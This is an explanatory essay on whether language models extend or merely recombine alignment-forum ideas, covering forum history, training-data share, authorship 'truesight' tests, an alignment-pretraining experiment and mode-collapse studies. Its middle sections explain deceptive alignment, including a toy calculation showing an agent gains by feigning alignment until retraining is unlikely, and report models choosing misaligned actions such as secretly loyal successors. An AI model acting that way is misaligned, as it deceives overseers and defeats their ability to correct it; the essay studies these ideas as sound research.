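# Do language models extend alignment-forum ideas or only recombine them?

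## What is the forum canon, and what would it mean to extend it?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers run experiments and prove theorems, and they also argue at length about systems that nobody has built yet. Much of that argument has taken place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Developers have trained large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, on a good part of this writing, and researchers now ask these models for alignment ideas. A model's answer may contain an idea that was on neither site, or it may only recombine ideas that were already there. To tell which, researchers need some agreement on what the sites contain and what would count as new.

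### The two forums and their canon

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, founded LessWrong in March 2009 and seeded it with his essays from an earlier group blog, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He grouped the essays into "sequences" meant to be read in order. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 and replaced a smaller site, the Agent Foundations Forum, according to a separate EA Forum entry.

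The LessWrong team runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum from one database, and a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum when a member or administrator promotes it. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), the Alignment Forum's guide for newcomers, reported several hundred contributors, about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Only 50 to 100 people could post without review. They worked at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and at university centres. Everyone else can submit a post to the Alignment Forum for review or publish on LessWrong, where readers sort posts largely by voting. On LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, which lists posts on the mathematical and philosophical theory of agency, a 2022 essay by John Wentworth has 317 points, while about twenty posts, most from late 2025 and early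 2026, have one point each.

The founders argued for a forum over a journal because posts appear at once, many readers rate them, and a newcomer finds the whole discussion in one place. Existing journals and conferences had also served this kind of work badly. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, blame slow review, a shortage of suitable reviewers and the weight that machine-learning conferences put on benchmark scores. Attempts to improve this are recent. The first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, which came out of a 2024 alignment conference, held nine workshop papers. In 2026 MacKinlay and Riedel's Alignment Journal named its editors and began to invite papers, with plans for open submissions in October. Its scope includes "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". But when a reader of the first announcement asked about very speculative philosophy,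 one of the organizers replied that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new journal, so the work that is hardest to check will probably stay on the forums for some time.

The forum canon consists of the concepts, arguments, examples and vocabulary about AI alignment that recur on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and that regulars expect newcomers to know. An old About page on LessWrong warns newcomers that the site "makes heavy use of previously introduced topics" and points them to its pages of concepts and jargon. The Alignment Forum's guide recommends reading four sequences first, among them *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. One reader later commented that they had followed the list literally and, for a while, knew of nothing else important to read. Reading lists also lag behind the canon as it changes, and another reader objected that this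 one had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.

The canon includes the following six ideas. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and protection from shutdown. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure once someone optimizes hard for it. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. In the treacherous turn, a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

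### Work that only argument can judge

Most of these ideas began as arguments that nobody could have settled by experiment at the time. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by a measured score, and what he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics, by experiments or proofs. In conceptual research, they must rely on "just thinking about it"; his standard cases are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Work can involve a lot of conceptual thinking and still fall outside this last category. Einstein's relativity, for example, was a conceptual breakthrough, but people could check it using predictions and mathematics.

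Conceptual alignment research is alignment work that people judge mainly by argument, because neither experiment nor formal proof settles its questions. For this reason, Carlsmith expects it to be harder to automate than empirical alignment research.

Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that seeks mathematical and philosophical accounts of agency, goals and decision-making. Its proofs belong to Carlsmith's normal science, but choosing its definitions is conceptual work. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes his working days as reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He runs no experiments, since the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist. A proof can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the theorem describes the agents that matter, and Altair grants that the field is still working out which mathematical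 objects are the right ones. A long reply to his post argues that, because humans and current models are both partly agent-like, a theory with no testable consequences for either gives little reason to trust it.

### One idea, before and after 2019

Relative to the canon, an output can be a restatement, a recombination or an extension. A restatement has the same content as something in the canon, perhaps in other words. A recombination joins existing ideas in a new way but adds no new concept, distinction or result. An extension adds a concept, distinction, argument or result that the canon did not contain and that lets people draw a conclusion, pose a question or reject a proposal that they could not before. Novelty alone is not enough, because it is easy to coin a term that nobody needs.

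*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates these definitions. It examines what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. In the paper's terms, the training process is the base optimizer and such a network is a mesa-optimizer. Their objectives can differ. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training score is the same either way. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Outer alignment is the match between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on, and inner alignment is the match between that training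 objective and the network's own objective.

The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, and a toy example carries the reasoning. An agent runs five times on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can alter the agent only after the first two runs, and if the agent has gone to B, training replaces its objective with A. An agent that heads for B at once gets there a single time. An agent that goes to A twice keeps its objective and then reaches B three times. By its own measure, the misaligned agent does better by looking aligned. Hubinger and colleagues proposed three necessary conditions for this behaviour:

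- The agent's objective extends across training updates.
- The agent has some model of the objective that training selects for.
- The agent expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

Hubinger and colleagues built on older ideas. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai posted on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an encyclopedia article probably from 2016, contains the core idea: enough optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer with goals of its own, as natural selection produced humans, whose aims no longer track reproduction. The article lists four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever such pressure acts. One is that the pressure is too weak to create a "daemon". Hubinger and colleagues reuse the evolution example, cite Bostrom's treacherous turn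 as the extreme case, and describe deceptive alignment as an instance of "adversarial Goodhart", a category from earlier work by David Manheim and Garrabrant. They say they hope to replace the "daemons" framing, which they considered misleading.

The paper does more than rename the daemons, which would have been a restatement, or join them to the treacherous turn, which would have been a recombination. Its distinction between inner and outer alignment makes clear that a flawless reward function could still produce a system with the wrong goal. Its three conditions, which have no counterpart in the Arbital article, let someone ask whether deception could arise in a particular training setup. The paper also argues that some training pressures could discourage deception while others encourage it. A penalty on computing time would disfavour deception, since watching for opportunities takes computation.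 A preference for compact networks might favour it, because a deceptive system can look up the training objective in its surroundings instead of storing all of it. The paper describes this work as speculative, and none of it came from an experiment.

The paper's term has replaced the older one, and LessWrong's *Mesa optimization* page now lists "optimization daemons" as an earlier name for the concept. That is weak evidence of an extension, since a good name can spread without any new content. The questions that the paper made it possible to ask are better evidence.

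### The three kinds side by side

Restatements of the paper are common and often useful. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a meme to explain it to general readers and openly aims to popularize the subject. Three invented passages show how a restatement differs from similar kinds of writing.

| Kind | Invented passage | What it adds |
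|---|---|---|
| Restatement | A model can learn which behaviour its trainers reward without taking on their goal. If its own goal reaches past the end of training, behaving well until then is its best strategy. | Only the wording is new. |
| Recombination | Arms inspectors deter cheating with surprise visits. Developers could likewise resume training at random moments after release, so that a deceptive model could never count on the threat being over. | It joins random inspection to the paper's condition about the threat of modification, from which the conclusion follows directly. |
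| Possible extension | Surprise retraining would shrink the payoff from deception without removing it. Deception needs only a threat that becomes less likely, so the condition that the threat must go away is too strict. | It corrects one of the three conditions and undercuts the inspection proposal. |

The last passage rests on a calculation with the paper's grid. It assumes that developers retrain with probability *q* after each of the three later runs, and that retraining replaces the objective of an agent that has just gone to B. An agent that behaved well during training and then heads for B every time can expect 1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² visits. That is 3 when *q* = 0, as in the paper, and 1.75 when *q* = 0.5, which is still more than the single visit an agent gets by going to B at once. The advantage disappears only at *q* = 1. If the runs continued without limit, the total would approach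 1/*q*, so an agent could gain from waiting even if the threat of retraining never ended.

The passage is only a possible extension for two reasons. Somebody may have made the point years ago in a comment thread. Hubinger and colleagues also come close to it when they note that an agent unable to tell training from deployment could still gain by sometimes defecting at random, so a strict reader might consider the calculation a minor addition to that remark. The algebra also settles only what happens on the grid, and whether real training resembles the grid is again a conceptual question.

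### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Well before large language models existed, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction between combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Combinational creativity links familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity produces new ideas within an accepted style of thought. Transformational creativity changes the style itself by altering or dropping one of its constraints. Her example is August Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring when chemists thought organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms.

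Recombination corresponds roughly to the combinational kind, and extension covers much of the other two. Correcting a condition in the 2019 paper would be exploration, while transformation would mean dropping something the paper takes for granted. For example, the paper takes for granted that an agent's objective is stored in the network's parameters, where training can change it, rather than in notes the agent keeps from one run to the next.

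Boden's categories only loosely match the distinction between recombining and extending. Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is Boden's example of a combination, yet it contributed something new to physiology and would count here as an extension. Boden also concedes that no clear line separates exploration from transformation. Even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. People can therefore agree on every fact about an output and still disagree about how to label it.

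Boden writes that most of the historically new work of professional scientists and artists is exploratory; even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that rare moments of transformation had opened. If only transformations counted as extensions, most human alignment research wouldn't count either. She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If a model with no exposure to the 2019 paper came up with the idea of deceptive alignment unaided, it would be restating an idea already in the canon, but this would still be strong evidence of ability. That is why some researchers withhold a concept from a model and test whether it can reach the concept itself.

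The labels "extension" and "recombination" also do not measure an idea's worth. The Alignment Journal accepts insightful synthesis without requiring strict novelty, and a good recombination can be hard to find. Boden thought combination was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for computers, because generating new pairings was trivial but picking out the valuable ones took a store of knowledge that no program had in 2009. Language models now have much of that knowledge, but having it does not guarantee that they select well.

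### Three claims that can come apart

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers use example answers, ratings and scored tasks to turn this predictor into an assistant. When the model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, a program picks one according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats. This process, called sampling, can produce different answers to the same prompt. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, so a later forum post can reach the model only through its prompt or a search.

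The complaint that language models "just repeat LessWrong" combines three claims. The first is that models mostly repeat the canon. Testing it means collecting many outputs and sorting them, and the answer may vary with the model, the prompt and the topic. The second is that models cannot extend the canon. One clear extension refutes it, even among many restatements. The third is that exposure to the canon causes the repetition. Testing it requires a comparison, ideally between models that differ only in how much forum writing their training included.

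Any of these can hold without the others. A model might restate the canon in ninety-nine answers and extend it in the hundredth. Another might rarely repeat anything because it keeps producing new recombinations, yet never extend the canon. Repetition might also have sources other than forum posts. Post-training may reward the typical answer, sampling may favour it, or a problem may have only a few sensible answers, which people who had never read LessWrong would also give. In those cases, removing the forums from the training data would not stop the repetition, and the model would lose knowledge it needs to recognize an old idea.

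## How much forum writing do models absorb, and does it change what they say?

Forums can cause models to repeat the canon only if forum posts reach models in some quantity and text about AI in the training data affects models' answers. The evidence that the posts reach models is good, though mostly indirect. The best evidence that such text affects answers is a controlled experiment on how models behave, which did not examine their ideas.

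### Forum posts in the training data

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive probably holds over 100 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. It leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media but not LessWrong, whose posts are public. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. At the time of the forum post *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*, neither LessWrong nor the Alignment Forum used that file to turn away AI scrapers.

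Anyone can also download the posts in bulk. *lesswrong 260509*, a public scrape from May 2026, holds 45,933 posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,338 comments averaging 106 words. That makes about 157 million words, three-fifths of them in comments. The scrape doesn't show whether any developer used this text.

Counts from actual training corpora are scarce. The best-documented corpus is C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl with about 156 billion tokens. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted its tokens by website and found that even the largest contributor, Google's patent site, supplied well under 1%. The programmer Simon Willison used a Washington Post tool to look up his own blog, and reports in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart* that it had 189,767 tokens in C4, or 0.0001% of the total. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for LessWrong.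 Alignment writing can also enter a corpus through other sites. In RedPajama, another open corpus, more than 12% of the documents came from the preprint server arXiv, which hosts many alignment papers.

Developers have disclosed less over time. Meta named C4 and a second Common Crawl extract among the sources of its first LLaMA model, but the documentation for LLaMA 2 does not identify the training data, as *Keeping content out of LLM training datasets* points out. The developers of today's strongest closed models do not publish which sites they train on, how much weight they give each one, or what their filters remove. Outsiders therefore have to infer the training data from the models' outputs.

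Forum users have found that some models can name the author of an unsigned text. This ability, which they call "truesight", is a clue to how much forum writing models absorb. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi tested an Anthropic model on texts he had written after its knowledge cutoff and never put online, so neither training nor a web search could have supplied them. Given a 500-word English piece on the philosophy of science, the model consistently named him. When he shortened the piece from the end, removing one awkwardly built sentence reduced correct answers from six in twelve to none, which suggests that the model was using his style as well as his subject. In another test, he supplied only two short messages about identifying Finnish writers. Twelve of thirty answers named him, one got his first name wrong, and the other seventeen named a different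 Finnish LessWrong user.

Others had mixed results. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the same model recognised her unpublished drafts and even writing from her school days. *Claude knows who you are* reports that the model also reliably identified its author, who claims only a tiny presence on the internet, but one commenter counted four successes and four failures and thought the successes came from the topics. A follow-up by the same author, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, found that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never guessed correctly. Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.8 not to answer or it was just weaker.

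The people who ran these informal tests already knew the answer, and successes are probably more likely to be posted than failures. Still, a model could hardly learn a little-known person's sentence habits from descriptions of LessWrong, so the successes are good evidence that it trained on text by these authors. They do not show how much of that text it trained on, or whether the text came from LessWrong itself, a mirror site or a personal blog. The failure of Opus 4.8 does not show that its training data lacked the posts, since post-training can hide an ability that pretraining produced.

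### A small share of all text, a large share of one subject

LessWrong must be a tiny part of any web-scale corpus, but its small share matters less than it seems. In the following illustration, only the size of the LessWrong scrape is measured. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the whole May 2026 scrape. At about four tokens for every three words, LessWrong would contribute 210 million tokens, or 0.002% of the total.

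LessWrong could supply most of the training text on a narrow subject such as deceptive alignment. If 2% of LessWrong's text (4.2 million tokens) and one in ten million tokens in the rest of the corpus (1 million tokens) deal with the subject, LessWrong supplies 81% of the training text on it. If the rest of the corpus discusses the subject ten times as much as assumed here, LessWrong's share falls to 30%, which is still more than ten thousand times its share of the whole corpus.

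The real figure could be higher or lower, because developers delete duplicates and pages they consider poor, and sometimes repeat sources they consider good. Papers, books and podcasts also restate the canon, so it makes up a larger share of the text on such a subject than LessWrong alone does. A developer who blocked the two forums would therefore still train on much of what they contain.

### Can an argument in the training data persuade a model?

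Some writers now publish partly in the hope of influencing future models. Scott Alexander doubts that this will work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he imagines writing a good argument for atheism and asks whether models trained on it would be more likely to be atheists. He expects alignment training to outweigh the essay, because companies will train models to be neutral on religion, and even if they don't, the other traits they train will shape the models' religious opinions.

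Alexander then supposes that this training changes or stops working. One essay would barely affect a model that averaged the opinions in its corpus, which includes millennia of religious writing. A superintelligent model that thought the question through would get far beyond anything in the essay. The essay could matter only in a "sweet spot" between these cases, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would put a model there.

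His point about averaging depends on his choice of subject, religion, which has an enormous literature. Deceptive alignment got its name in 2019 and has a small literature, much of it on the two forums, so a single well-known post could noticeably affect the average. Companies also have less reason to train models to be neutral about whether inner alignment is a useful concept than about whether God exists.

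A model can repeat an argument without being persuaded by it. It may return the standard argument about deceptive alignment because that is the most likely continuation of the prompt, regardless of how it would answer if asked whether the argument is sound. Alexander says that GPT sometimes points him to his own old blog posts when he asks about a topic. His claim that later training dominates is easier to test, and researchers have tested something close to it.

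### An experiment that changed the text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study that first appeared in December 2025, asked whether models behave worse because so much of their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is small by current standards. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text, and the comparison varied what that text contained about AI:

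- The first model had ordinary, unfiltered text.
- For the second, a keyword filter removed most text about AI. It flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and the researchers filled the gap with other documents from the same collection.
- The third had the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the misaligned option. These made up about 1% of its training data.
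- The fourth had the same amount of synthetic text in which the AI considers the choice and takes the aligned option.

The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters and science fiction.

The researchers measured behaviour with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 generated from published material on AI safety. Each question describes a scenario with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, including *AI 2027* and essays by Carlsmith, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers made no synthetic documents for them. Every model answered each question in eight formats, with the two options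 in both orders.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that also went through post-training and had an instruction describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Before post-training, article questions | Before post-training, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
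| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The misaligned examples raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Removing the text about AI helped, but much less than adding aligned examples.

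Post-training consisted of about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model given aligned examples still chose the misaligned action 25 points less often than the unfiltered model, while the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to 6. The model given misaligned examples ended up better than the unfiltered model, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier for post-training to target. But when the researchers added misaligned examples only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time before post-training and still did so 43% of the time afterwards. Alexander's expectation that later training dominates therefore holds for only some of these interventions.

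The effect of removing AI text is less certain than that of adding good examples. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position, and averaging over both orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%, the level expected by chance. On most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If the filtered model had picked it 60% of the time, its score would have risen from 31% to about 35%, so position probably explains only part of the gap between the two models. The researchers also trained each model only once, because of the cost, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

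The experiment also has some bearing on a strategy Alexander mentions, publishing 5,000 novels to shift what models absorb. The researchers tried adding 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The stories worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. Most of their text was plot and scenery, while the documents closely resembled the test, so better-targeted fiction might still work.

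### What the experiment leaves open about ideas

Tice and colleagues show that text about AI can change which of two actions a model picks when it answers as an AI. They did not test whether such text narrows a model's ideas about alignment. The models chose between two prewritten answers and never had to propose an explanation, a research direction or an objection. A model's behavior could therefore improve without it gaining or losing any ideas about alignment, and its range of ideas could also narrow without affecting its score.

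The study also did not isolate forum writing. Its filter removed documents that mentioned MIRI or existential risk, but also ones that mentioned Skynet, machine-learning terms or, in one case, a land-mine-seeking robot. If the filter flagged 9.3% of the illustrative 10-trillion-token corpus, LessWrong would make up only about 0.02% of the flagged text. The documents added in the study totaled 5.5 billion tokens, about 26 times the whole of LessWrong, although 500 million tokens were enough for the versions that received them late in training.

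The researchers released their models, so someone could ask the filtered and unfiltered ones for alignment ideas and compare the diversity of the answers, meaning how many kinds of idea they contain and how evenly they spread over those kinds. The result would be hard to interpret, because the filtered model has seen so little about AI in high-stakes situations that it may not understand the questions, and models this small write poor research proposals anyway. A better test would compare larger models whose training data differed only in forum text and still included other writing on alignment. One complete training run at the size used in this study cost about $35,000, but a model capable of useful conceptual work would cost far more to train.

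### Forum vocabulary as a cue

The wording of a prompt also affects which training data a model draws on. People who write "mesa-optimizer" have usually read the forums or work that grew out of them, so text containing the word tends to continue with forum distinctions, examples and conclusions, and a model trained to predict such text tends to do the same. The same problem described in plain words could have come from a safety engineer, an economist writing about employees who behave well only under supervision, or a regulator worried about cars that cheat on emissions tests.

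An invented example illustrates how much a prompt's wording could matter. Suppose a model gives the standard forum answer 80% of the time when it writes in the forum style and 10% of the time otherwise. If a plainly worded prompt leads it to write in the forum style 20% of the time, it gives the standard answer 24% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). If forum vocabulary in the prompt raises the use of that style to 95%, the model gives the standard answer 76.5% of the time, even though its knowledge is the same. Post-training complicates this picture and may also cause mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a few typical answers whatever the wording.

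The tables in Tice and colleagues contain some evidence that the effect of a short cue depends on a model's training text. The researchers tested the post-trained models with and without the instruction "You are an AI assistant." In the unfiltered model, that sentence raised the rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. In the model trained on little AI text, the rate stayed at 31% on the article questions and rose from 25% to 26% on the textbook questions. The sentence apparently triggered expectations about AI assistants that only the unfiltered model had learned. However, the differences are modest, and a cue that assigns the model a role may not have the same effect as forum vocabulary, which would invoke a body of argument.

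A second hint comes from an Estonian reader's reply to Järviniemi. The reader gave Opus 4.7 three pairs of messages and asked it ten times per pair who had written them. The model named the alignment researcher Rauno Arike once for each of two pairs and seven times for the third. The reader said the main difference was that the third pair mentioned MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The messages also differed in other ways, and the model was only guessing who wrote them, so the result shows at most that one community term can change such a guess.

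A direct test would be to ask a model the same question in forum terms and in plain terms. One prompt could be "How can developers detect a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer before deployment?" The other could be "Training may produce a system with an aim of its own, and that system may behave well so that its makers will not alter it. How could they find this out before releasing it?" The plain version has to spell out everything the jargon implies, or the two questions would differ.

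Researchers would collect many answers to each prompt from a model without web search and sort them by the idea they contain. Someone should first put all the answers into plain language, because forum jargon would show the sorters which prompt had produced an answer. *Truesight*, a forum post on identifying authors, proposes similar controls, such as paraphrasing a text or masking the names in it to see what a model was relying on. A third prompt in the vocabulary of another field, such as economics, would show whether forum terms have a special effect or whether any jargon pulls answers towards its own field.

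If answers to the forum-worded prompt clustered around canonical proposals and answers to the plainly worded one did not, vocabulary would partly explain the repetition, and users could reduce it by rewording their questions. If both sets clustered equally, the repetition would have another cause. More varied answers would not necessarily be better, since a technical term can also help a model find the relevant knowledge. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for alignment questions, although anyone with access to a current model could run it in an afternoon.

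## Why do models return familiar ideas when asked for new ones?

Mode collapse could come from pretraining on text that people have already written, preference training that may reward typical answers, or data that different companies may share. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern. Nearly all the evidence concerns everyday writing or research in general, not alignment.

### Training to predict likely text

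Pretraining teaches a model roughly how often people write each thing. If most people who write a metaphor about time compare it to a river, a model that predicts text well will do so too. Asking for something new does not remove this tendency, because the model then produces what usually follows such a request, and much of what people present as new is fairly ordinary. If pretraining were the only cause, a model's answers would be about as varied as people's.

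Sampling can make a model return its likeliest ideas even more often. The temperature setting, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives one idea a probability of 60% and forty others 1% each. The likeliest idea appears in 60% of answers at *T* = 1 and in 99% at *T* = 0.5. The model can still produce the other forty, but a user would hardly ever see them. Real systems apply temperature to fragments of text, so the effect on whole ideas doesn't follow this calculation exactly.

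To test whether models give less varied answers than people, researchers need human answers to the same questions. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared people with ten open models, each with 7 billion parameters, on two simple tasks. One was to choose a colour for each of 199 words, and the other was to judge similarity, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. To simulate a population, they varied each model's prompt or temperature. No model matched human diversity on colours, and only a few did on similarity. Among people, the estimated probability that a population has more than one concept for a word was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. For most models this probability was very low, and it generally did not rise for politicians.

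That is more concentration than pretraining alone should produce, but the experiment could not isolate the effect of pretraining. Almost all the models had been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller set of examples. The only purely pretrained model gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of their results.

### Preference training

In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the preferred kind more often. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that annotators tend to favour answers to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias, because it reflects the raters' actual preferences.

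In the standard theory of preference training, a mild bias toward familiar answers could have a large effect. The trained model gives answer *y* a probability proportional to *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β), where *p* is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward learned from the ratings, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters' preference for familiar answers adds α log *p*(*y*) to the reward. Among equally good answers, the new probability is then proportional to *p*(*y*) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, training squares the probabilities. A model that used to give one answer half the time and ten equally good others 5% of the time each would then give the first answer 91% of the time.

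If this account is right, diversity should fall during preference training. Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models. In each pair, one model had gone through preference training and the other generally had not. The preference-trained model was usually less diverse than its counterpart or about the same, with exceptions in the Gemma family. On the similarity task, preference training lowered the probability of more than one concept by about 8 percentage points. Most models fell short of people by much more than that, so preference training explains only part of the shortfall in this experiment.

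*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that training on example answers preserved diversity and that preference training then reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, got answers that all had the same meaning. Some of this agreement is desirable because the questions are factual. The paper also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Example answers can therefore also teach a model a stock pattern, and a few thousand may be enough. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that whether training on example answers increases or reduces variety depends on the model and the data, and that some models are more varied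 than the human text they should match.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges. A model might therefore rate an unusual idea highly even though it would rarely write one.

A LessWrong user called janus discussed mode collapse early, in the 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Murthy and colleagues cite. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) compared 4,374 stories and found those from GPT-3.5 Turbo more generic than those from earlier OpenAI models. The paper suggests that too much alignment training may be the cause, but it didn't test this. It presents itself as the first known report in the literature that large language models could suffer from mode collapse.

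### Similar answers from different companies

If shared training data causes repetition, models from different companies should give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for similarity both within one model and between models. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per query from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. Two answers with almost the same embedding have a similarity close to 1.

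The average similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Some shared whole phrases. For example, when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, a plot of the results showed one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

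Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may be similar because companies share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote, but they leave the cause open. The similarity is weak evidence for either explanation, because two models trained on entirely separate collections of human writing could still both learn that people compare time to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, also question Jiang and colleagues' reference point, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. That similarity is only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they score much higher even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median of 0.70 to 0.72 for same-prompt answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they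 sorted the ideas, 20% or 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some of it is real repetition.

Sorting the answers by content shows one dominant idea with many rare alternatives, rather than two main ideas. Of 2,150 time metaphors from models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. Of 750 metaphors from newer models, 81% used a river. Time was also among the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

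Nobody knows whether people would choose the river comparison less often than models do. It goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a model that uses it constantly may be copying human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Models propose bridges between existing work

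A human baseline is easier to find for research ideas, since researchers publish theirs. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 papers with ideas that models proposed from the same background reading. About half the papers came from three machine-learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences.

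For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified the earlier papers that had probably inspired it, about six on average. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one idea with a motivation and a method. Another model sorted all the human and model ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. One kind of motivation, the "bridge opportunity", is that separate lines of work ought to be connected. One kind of method, synthesis, combines or reconciles existing approaches.

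The table also gives normalized entropy, a measure of idea diversity. It is 0 if every idea falls into one category and 1 if the ideas are spread evenly over all seven.

| | Human papers | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by a bridge | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas whose main method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Diversity of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Diversity of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

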